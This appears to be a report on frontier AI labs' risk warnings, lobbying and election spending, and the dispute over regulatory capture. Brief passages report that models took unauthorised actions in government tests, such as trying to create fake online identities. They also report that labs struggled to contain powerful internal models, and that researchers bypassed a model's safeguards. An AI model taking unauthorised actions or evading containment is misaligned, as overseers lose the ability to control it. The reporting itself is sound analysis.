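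In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2, that staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell, so withholding Model 2 is not clear evidence of caution.

Meta's main step is Zuckerberg's August plan to have the board review releases. The plan would correct a problem the index's reviewers found in June, which was that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment. However, Zuckerberg controls the board. Meta's delay of Muse is better evidence that it acts on the risks it describes, because it held back a product.

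On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

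OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. The report does not establish how common these fears are, but it fits the statement that employees signed in July and a researcher's remark to Fortune in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

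### Whether companies that warn more also do more

Companies that warn more about AI risk generally test more, disclose more and accept more outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI finish at or near the top of all the rankings, and Meta, whose leaders dismissed the danger for years, does worse. But xAI got an F, even though Musk has been warning about superintelligence for longer than most of the other leaders. Microsoft did fairly well, scoring 73% on its White House promises, even though it made them soon after Nadella had played down the danger of AGI.

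The link between companies' warnings and their actions is weaker for the gravest risks. Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI on governance but only level with it on existential safety, where both got a D+. During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models took 19 unauthorised actions, such as trying to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts may partly reflect how much the institute tested each model, but they are not evidence that the company with the strongest warnings has the best-behaved models.

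A separate comparison by Guidelight AI Standards, which graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that escapes, also favours OpenAI. The design firm ZURB reported that OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had actually paused work, and that Anthropic and Meta came last. A lawyer said labs generally lack such plans because a company that breaks a very specific promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing.

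Warnings have not usually made the labs slow down. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* that both labs released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public in the same two weeks as their June warnings. OpenAI later paused training, but it did so after an incident. The clearest case of a lab slowing its training because of a forecast is Anthropic's delay of its next models. So far, that delay is a small fraction of the extra time Amodei wants for safety research.

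## What the companies spend on lobbying and elections

The companies also spend money to influence the rules that might force them to slow down. In the United States they pay lobbyists to persuade officials, and some pay for election campaigning. Anthropic and Meta now spend far more on elections than on federal lobbying.

### What lobbying disclosures cover

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports on who lobbied the federal government, for whom, on which subjects and at what cost. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a database of these reports, explains that a company's own figure should already include what it paid outside firms. Adding the firms' figures to the company's would therefore count the same money twice.

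A company reports one total for all the subjects it lobbies on, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on AI. Meta reported $7.08 million for the first quarter of 2026, and the excerpt of its filing published by Quiver Quantitative covers encryption, digital services taxes and free trade agreements, among many other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports a record $130 million for 2025. That figure covers only AI, but it includes many clients, so it can't be compared with one company's total.

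Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

The federal reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, although most of the frontier safety bills that companies have fought over were state bills. The reports don't measure access to the president either. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg and Huang both sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Meta's lobbying total is also unlikely to reflect Zuckerberg's role in drafting the White House accord.

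### Federal lobbying by company

| Company | 2025 | 2026 so far | Months covered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | About $19.0 million | January–September |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | About $8.8 million | January–June |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million or $13.10 million | About $6.5 million | January–June |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million or $9.36 million | About $5 million | January–June |
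| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million | April–June only |
| Anthropic | About $3–3.5 million (estimate) | $3.53 million | January–June |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $2.22 million | January–June |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The figure for Amazon and the lower ones for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Bloomberg's count, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The two counts may differ because some subsidiaries file separately. Alphabet's spending has been roughly steady. Its 2026 figure matches the lower count, so comparing it with the higher figure of $16.62 million would wrongly suggest a cut.

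Meta's 2026 total is the sum of $7.08 million from its first filing, $5.99 million for the second quarter (Quartz, 2026) and $5.9 million for the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Amazon's is the sum of $4.36 million for the second quarter, also from Quartz, and $4.4 million from *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026).

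The half-year figures for the other companies, except Nvidia, come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic's figure can be checked by adding the $1.56 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the first quarter in its official filing to the $1.97 million that Issue One found for the second, which gives $3.53 million.

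Anthropic's 2025 total is an estimate. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total below $3.53 million. Digi.no reports that the half-year figure nearly tripled, so the figure for the first half of 2025 was at least about $1.2 million. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million for the fourth, though Axios gives a slightly lower figure for the third.

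The seven companies together spent roughly $82 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 1.5% of the $5.33 billion total that LegiList counts for that year. Meta spent the most of the seven, and Bloomberg found that no other company in any industry spent more.

Spending is growing fastest at the companies that began lobbying most recently. Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024, and OpenAI about 70% more. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier. POGO's figure is well above Issue One's for the previous quarter, so it cannot simply be added to the table.

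An AI lab's total lobbying spending probably reflects its AI lobbying more closely than a platform company's does, because the lab has fewer other subjects to lobby on. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter. If Meta spent only a fifth of its lobbying budget on AI that quarter, it spent less on AI than Anthropic spent on all its lobbying.

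### Lobbying relative to revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). For every $1 million of that revenue, it spent about $116 on lobbying in the second quarter, the latest with a separate figure. By the same calculation, Alphabet spent $42 using Issue One's count of $5.3 million for the quarter, or about $28 using the lower count. These ratios are probably a little low, particularly Anthropic's, because the revenue comes from a later quarter than the lobbying and both companies were growing.

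Anthropic spends a share of its revenue on federal lobbying that is roughly three to four times Alphabet's. But Meta's share is close to Anthropic's, at about $101 for every $1 million of advertising revenue in the second quarter, so the ratio does not separate labs from platform companies.

All three companies spend about 0.01% of their revenue or less on lobbying. Any of them could spend several times as much without much effect on its finances, so the totals reflect what the companies think lobbying is worth more than what they can afford.

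### Super PACs and their donors

Federal law bars companies from giving money to candidates for Congress and limits what individuals can give. A super PAC (political action committee) can accept unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on advertising for or against a candidate, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns.

In April 2026, Anthropic set up an ordinary corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Its money comes from employees, who can each contribute at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

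The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, backs candidates who want lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman's donations are personal, so they are weak evidence of company policy, and OpenAI itself now asks for mandatory federal rules. Still, a legislator might reasonably wonder which position OpenAI would defend if a bill came close to passing.

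Anthropic donated $20 million of company money in February to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and another $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The $40 million is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

Some of Anthropic's leaders and staff also gave their own money. Amodei, its CEO, gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that some outlets reported a total of $1.26 million from employees and others reported $2.2 million. The difference is close to the size of Amodei's gift,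 so the higher figure may include it.

Earle also mentions that Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director and founder of Netflix, and his wife gave more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years. Those are personal donations to a party, so it would be misleading to count them as part of Anthropic's campaign on AI.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing The New York Times, reports that Meta set up its own committees and committed $65 million to state elections. That is about two and a half times the record amount Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The state election money fits Meta's opposition to state AI laws, and tallies of spending on congressional races would not include it.

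Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception, but the balance still leans toward that side, since Leading the Future's planned budget alone was three times as large.

Estimates of the AI industry's total election spending measure different things. Quartz reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, a figure that includes money the PACs had not yet spent. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $250 million on the midterms.

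### The contest over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June he lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in federal election records. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores.

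Earle describes a $10 million effort for Bores by groups affiliated with Anthropic, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. If the two accounts cover the same spending, Leading the Future spent about $11 million against him, and the two sides spent nearly the same amount. The result would then be poor evidence that higher spending decided the election.

Bores told The Intercept that the money had raised AI's profile as a political issue. As a defeated candidate, he had reason to look for a benefit, but more people probably did hear of the RAISE Act because of the campaign. Other legislators may also have learned that sponsoring an AI safety bill can bring an eight-figure advertising campaign against them.

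### The general election

Leading the Future was more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny reports that the group had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash against AI from voters in both parties.

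The network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Paying a new corporation can hide who ends up with the money, so super PAC records, like lobbying records, have gaps.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". In New York, however, the candidate at the centre of its side's campaign had lost.

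White counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of them. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Because AI groups put so little into contested races, most of this money probably came from the crypto industry, and the losses reflect crypto's choices more than AI's.

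### What the results can show about money's effect

A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of whether its spending worked, because the group can raise that rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the candidates backed by crypto and AI groups won every safe race, but that most of the money the groups spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost.

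The losses are also weaker evidence than they look. If the money had no effect and each of White's twelve races was an even contest, the groups would still have won three or fewer about 7% of the time (299 of the 4,096 possible combinations of results). The races were also not independent, because a national swing towards one party moves many close races in the same direction.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. The elections were a setback for candidates the industry supported, but they gave the winners no clear mandate on frontier AI. A voter who dislikes a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion about whether a federal agency should be able to block a model.

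Researchers could learn more by comparing each candidate's result with polls taken before the advertising began, and with the results of similar candidates who received no such help. Even with these comparisons, the effect of spending on the Bores race would be hard to measure, because both sides spent heavily and the effects may have cancelled out.

The election results show that heavy spending does not guarantee a friendly Congress, but the spending may still have influenced people who were never on the ballot as opponents of the industry. The results would not reveal whether a legislator decided against sponsoring a safety bill after watching what happened to Bores, or sponsored one in the hope of support from Public First.

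## The dispute over regulatory capture

Companies that ask for AI rules and companies that oppose them are both accused of wanting a government that works for them. The accusation mixes motive with effect. An executive may warn about AI, or play down the danger, because it helps the company. Showing that companies have changed the rules at the public's expense requires different evidence, because an executive's sincerity doesn't determine whether the rule they support is good for the public.

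### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) summarises his argument that companies with a lot at stake in a rule have stronger reasons to influence it than consumers, who each have little at stake.

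Suppose a weak rule saves five companies $1 billion and costs 340 million Americans the same total. Each company gains $200 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each American loses about $3 and will probably never hear of the rule. Such a rule can pass without bribery, because officials may hear more from the companies and depend on their expertise.

In Stigler's version of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later scholars also counted rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. By that definition, blocking a useful law can be capture just as much as writing a law to hurt rivals, but industry advice that leads to a good rule is not capture.

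*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because AI changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials need those firms' expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI agency, expects that a regulator would also face pressure from schools, health care, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. It also argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

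### The case that the warnings are self-serving

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulation, and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. His accusation depends on compliance costs not growing with a company's size. If testing and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay 40%.

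Aidan Gomez of Cohere is more concerned about who writes the rules. He responded to Amodei's September essay by objecting to letting "market-dominant" labs "define the rules and safety standards" (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, published a different criticism. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), compares AI executives with tobacco executives, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about a future catastrophe, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them. He points out that the executives who called for a moratorium on new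 language models in March 2023 did not stop their own work. He does not insist that they planned the strategy together. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P (2024) had raised the similar worry that safety talk could make harmful AI look respectable.

European events give Kayser-Bril some support. The proposed Digital Omnibus would delay the rules on uses such as hiring, where discrimination is already a problem, but leave the rules on frontier models largely unchanged. The opposite nearly happened in Washington, where the White House's talks with Senator Blackburn centred on child safety and deepfakes rather than frontier safety, so talk of catastrophe evidently did not push present harms off the agenda there.

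### The case that they are sincere

Garrison Lovely begins his reply in Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, by noting that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies in late 2024 were technology companies. If fear of extinction were good for business, Lovely argues, their leaders should have been spreading it. Yet he found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had explicitly said that AI could wipe out humanity.

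This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is weaker evidence about the labs, whose interests differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips whether or not its customers fear AI, while a lab may attract customers and recruits by looking responsible.

The timing of the warnings is better evidence for the labs. Altman was already warning about AI in 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, and his warnings became milder as the company came closer to making a profit. An executive using fear to raise money would have had little reason to soften the warnings at that point. The early warnings could still have helped OpenAI, for example by attracting researchers and donors to the new non-profit. Lovely also quotes an employee at a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with the main figures and concluded, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern."

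Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, because they invite investigations and lawsuits. A company that has described a danger in public will struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen it. But officials often respond to what models do rather than to what executives say about them. The Commerce Department restricted Fable after learning that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Mills reports that the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September 2026. With so many companies involved, their leaders' warnings were probably not the main reason.

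Anthropic suffered more clearly for its stance when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, although a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's limits on military use, not to its warnings about extinction. The episode therefore shows that the company will accept some losses for its principles, but it doesn't show that the company believes all of its own warnings.

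### What each motive would predict

Nobody can observe an executive's motives directly, but different motives should lead to different behaviour.

| Motive | What it would predict | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Support for rules that bind the company itself, and restraint even when rivals carry on | Anthropic backed five state measures; OpenAI paused training alone in September 2026 | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause |
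| Commercial strategy | The loudest warnings where the company is selling, and rules that cost rivals more | Three leading labs are designing standards for the industry | Anthropic's prospectus was milder than its executives; its proposed law would exempt small developers |
| A mixture | Real safeguards that give way when they threaten the company's place in the race | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research but recommends 60 to 90 for everyone | OpenAI's pause was costly, and no rival had agreed to match it |

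Sacks's theory about start-ups fits Anthropic's June framework poorly. The framework would impose no duties on a developer with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget, however much computing power the developer used. Such a company might worry about becoming subject to the rules as it grew, but the rules would not keep it out of the market.

Gomez's complaint is stronger because it does not depend on compliance costs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could exempt every small company from their standards and still favour their own testing methods.

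A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, since this costs them little and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". OpenAI's September proposals fit this motive well if, as The Next Web argued, well-resourced labs already do everything the proposals list. Such a law could still protect the public from a competitor that does less.

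A mixture of motives fits the labs' behaviour best, but it can explain almost anything after the fact. A proper test would be to predict when labs will weaken or drop a safeguard. If commercial pressure usually wins, they should keep cheap safeguards and drop expensive ones. The weakened promises to pause fit that pattern, but OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms do not. The balance of motives also seems to differ between companies. Anthropic has supported more binding rules than OpenAI, though the federal bill it drafted was weaker than its published plan.

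### The same test for companies that oppose rules

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, since the accusation can serve the accuser's interests. Cohere competes with the labs that Gomez criticises, and Sacks is a technology investor. These financial interests do not make their criticism wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic's revenue and its warnings.

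A company that sincerely believed in openness would publish the weights of its best models even when it could earn more by keeping them private. It would also have little reason to resist checks that don't restrict access to its models. Zuckerberg promises to open only some of Meta's models. Pielemeier and colleagues found that his August essay does not mention external audits, though Meta accepted an outside auditor in the White House accord a few weeks later.

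Meta also kept opposing strict rules after its view of the danger changed, which suggests that its stated reasons were not its only ones. But there is a sincere case for openness, and people with no product to sell also make it, including Matt Lane of Fight for the Future.

The other common argument against regulation is competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri replies that any lead would be too brief to justify this, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation, and that a race without safeguards gives more people access to dangerous tools.

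Abiri then concludes that the argument survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story. Sacks likewise infers Anthropic's motives from how it benefits, and both conclusions need further evidence. One useful check is whether a company worried about China also supports export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic and Meta do, but Huang lobbied to relax them. Meta's support is weak evidence of sincerity, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

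Sacks also argues that if America does not build a technology, somebody else will. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that trying to stop technology is "like ordering the tides to stop". If he is right, a slowdown in one country would achieve little. But audits and incident reports do not stop development, so his argument is not a reason to oppose them.

### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues studied influence through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was anonymous. The researchers showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

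| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately or at social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and access to computing power affect what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies hold back some facts and publicise others |
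| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the coverage that officials and voters see |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies reward politicians who agree with them |

Companies can set the agenda long before anyone drafts a bill. When a company publishes its own safety framework, legislators may take it as the starting point for a law. A company can also move the discussion into technical detail, where it knows more than anyone else involved. The former staffer compared debating a company on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

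Companies sometimes draft bills and agreements themselves. Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft federal bill in 2026, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House accord. This saves officials time, but it also lets a company choose the definitions and exceptions that others then have to debate.

The influence of hiring is harder to judge. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, left to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered, although several expected them to become more common once there were rules to interpret. Industry also pays for some technical posts inside government. These give Congress expertise it lacks, but the former staffer thought they sometimes made offices less likely to back the most extreme regulation.

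A company can influence research through funding without changing anyone's mind. It can support academics who already agree with it, and a university that needs the company's computers may choose projects that the company finds useful.

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's accusation. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said AI companies were not seeking regulatory barriers to competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. Another said barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

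Most of the experts also thought that American AI policy was not yet captured. These are informed opinions from early 2024 rather than measurements, and some are now out of date. Anthropic now earns about $17 billion a quarter, so lacking a successful business no longer explains why a lab would not want barriers. None of the experts thought that companies were trying to capture the institutions that regulate AI. Two years later, Google proposed a regulator that the industry would fund and partly govern.

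In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for similar tactics in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Warnings of catastrophe were not among the leading arguments.

Their counts depend heavily on judgement. Two readers coded each of the 100 articles, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21. Birhane and colleagues also counted attempts at capture, such as lobbying, whether or not they worked, and did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

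### What companies tell regulators in writing

Federal agencies often ask for public comments before they make a rule. A company with more technical knowledge than anyone else could use this process to overwhelm officials with evidence that only it can supply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 comments responding to 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. The study left out very short comments and mass mailings, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

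Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association nearly seven and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mainly cited websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of the self-citations.

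Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a company that can also speak to officials privately may have less need to cite sources in its public comments, and officials may trust a well-known company without them. Treating trade associations as a separate group also hides part of the industry's effort, since the associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Counting citations also cannot show which comments changed a rule.

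In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) examined the 10,068 responses to the White House's 2025 call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. They used a language model to sort the responses into six outlooks, such as support for rapid development or concern about safety, and read 45 closely.

They found the industry "far from monolithic". OpenAI, Amazon and Meta mostly wanted speed and few rules, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on voluntary standards and trust. Anthropic was the notable exception on safety, writing that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.

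The researchers classified 97% of the responses they kept as coming from civil society. That category includes individuals, trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan, so the figure overstates the share from public-interest groups.

Before the White House published the plan, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, predicted that it would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", according to Fortune. The plan suited the industry in many ways. But President Trump had ordered officials in January 2025 to remove barriers to AI, weeks before they asked for comments. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories. Officials who already agree with an industry may give it more than it requests, and the written comments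 cannot show how those officials came to agree.

### Safety language as an argument against oversight

A company can also use real safety work to argue that it needs no regulator. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies do this with tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which supports letting them follow their own frameworks. They also describe the science of testing as too new for detailed laws, which again favors voluntary rules. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei made a similar point about SB 1047 in 2024.

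Both descriptions can be true, since a test may detect one danger reliably and miss another. Yew and Judge are concerned that officials who see a safety technique only as protection may overlook how it changes the choice of laws. They do not argue that such techniques fail. Another of their examples is open-source software, which Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave out of the AI Act, citing its importance for innovation. The final Act included an exemption.

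They also compare AI evaluators with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies earned their fees from the banks whose bonds they rated, which gave them a reason to rate the bonds generously. Anthropic's leaked draft would have created a similar problem by letting a lab choose and pay its own evaluator, even though the fee could not depend on the result.

The AI Now Institute sees a related pattern in 2024, when the US government signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and much of the industry then fought SB 1047. In its view, companies welcomed oversight as long as they could lead it with their own expertise. Anthropic fits this account only partly, because it cautiously supported the amended bill.

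Yew and Judge's argument also fits some of the companies' 2026 proposals better than others. Anthropic still says that the evaluation industry is immature, but now asks for a law anyway. Google still cites the lack of agreed standards as a reason to begin with audits of procedure. A deadline for replacing those audits would help show whether Google is waiting for the science or avoiding stricter checks.

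### An antitrust exemption for safety

Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Mills reports the bill would create a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about national security threats, including distillation. Its sponsors say the law against price-fixing would still apply. Two months later Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

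Suppose three labs tell one another about a trick that gets past their safeguards. Each can fix its models sooner, and customers lose nothing. Now suppose the labs agree not to release a more capable model for 90 days. Safety researchers would gain time, but the labs would also avoid competing on new models during that period, and a cartel might make the same agreement for that reason.

As Mills describes it, the bill covers shared warnings. Amodei's plan for companies to agree to limit the rate of progress would need a much wider exemption. Even shared warnings have commercial value, because cooperating against distillation would make it harder for rivals to train cheap models on a leading lab's outputs.

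The exemption would be a good test of Gomez's accusation because Congress could attach conditions that would hamper a cartel but barely affect safety work. It could put a government official in the meetings, require the labs to publish their agreements and share the same warnings with smaller developers, and end the exemption after a few years unless legislators renewed it. The labs would have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how an attack works. But if they refused to disclose even the terms of an agreement, Gomez's suspicion would look much more plausible. If they accepted all these conditions, it would be hard to argue that safety was only a pretext.

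### Why influence is hard to prove

To prove capture, a researcher has to work out what officials would have done without the industry's influence. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having caused it. An agency's reference to a comment doesn't necessarily show that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of these references came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments they reject, partly to defend the rule in court.

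The best evidence of regulatory capture would be successive drafts of a law, alongside the private requests that companies made between drafts. Freedom-of-information requests produced some of this material in Europe, where Google's and OpenAI's objections can be compared with the final AI Act. Both companies avoided the high-risk label, but the label was a poor fit for models with many uses, so legislators might have rejected it even without the companies' objections.

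Divisions among the companies make regulatory capture even harder to prove. If Congress lets an agency block dangerous models, critics can call the law a victory for Anthropic. If it requires only certification, Google will have got what it wanted, and if it does nothing, Meta will have avoided a release delay. Almost any outcome will match some large company's wishes, so a match alone is weak evidence of capture.

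Divisions within the industry may also reduce its influence. A technical expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. Zuckerberg says that a month's delay could endanger American leadership, for example, but officials can now hear the opposing argument from Amodei.

According to Amodei, the large AI companies were united against California's SB 1047, which failed, but were split over SB 53, which became law. SB 53 was also milder, so the split among the companies may not be why it passed.

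Disagreement among companies can also stop a rule. Public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies disagree about chip exports, reportedly blocked the White House's draft order for an industry-funded regulator. One of the largest AI developers had wanted the plan.
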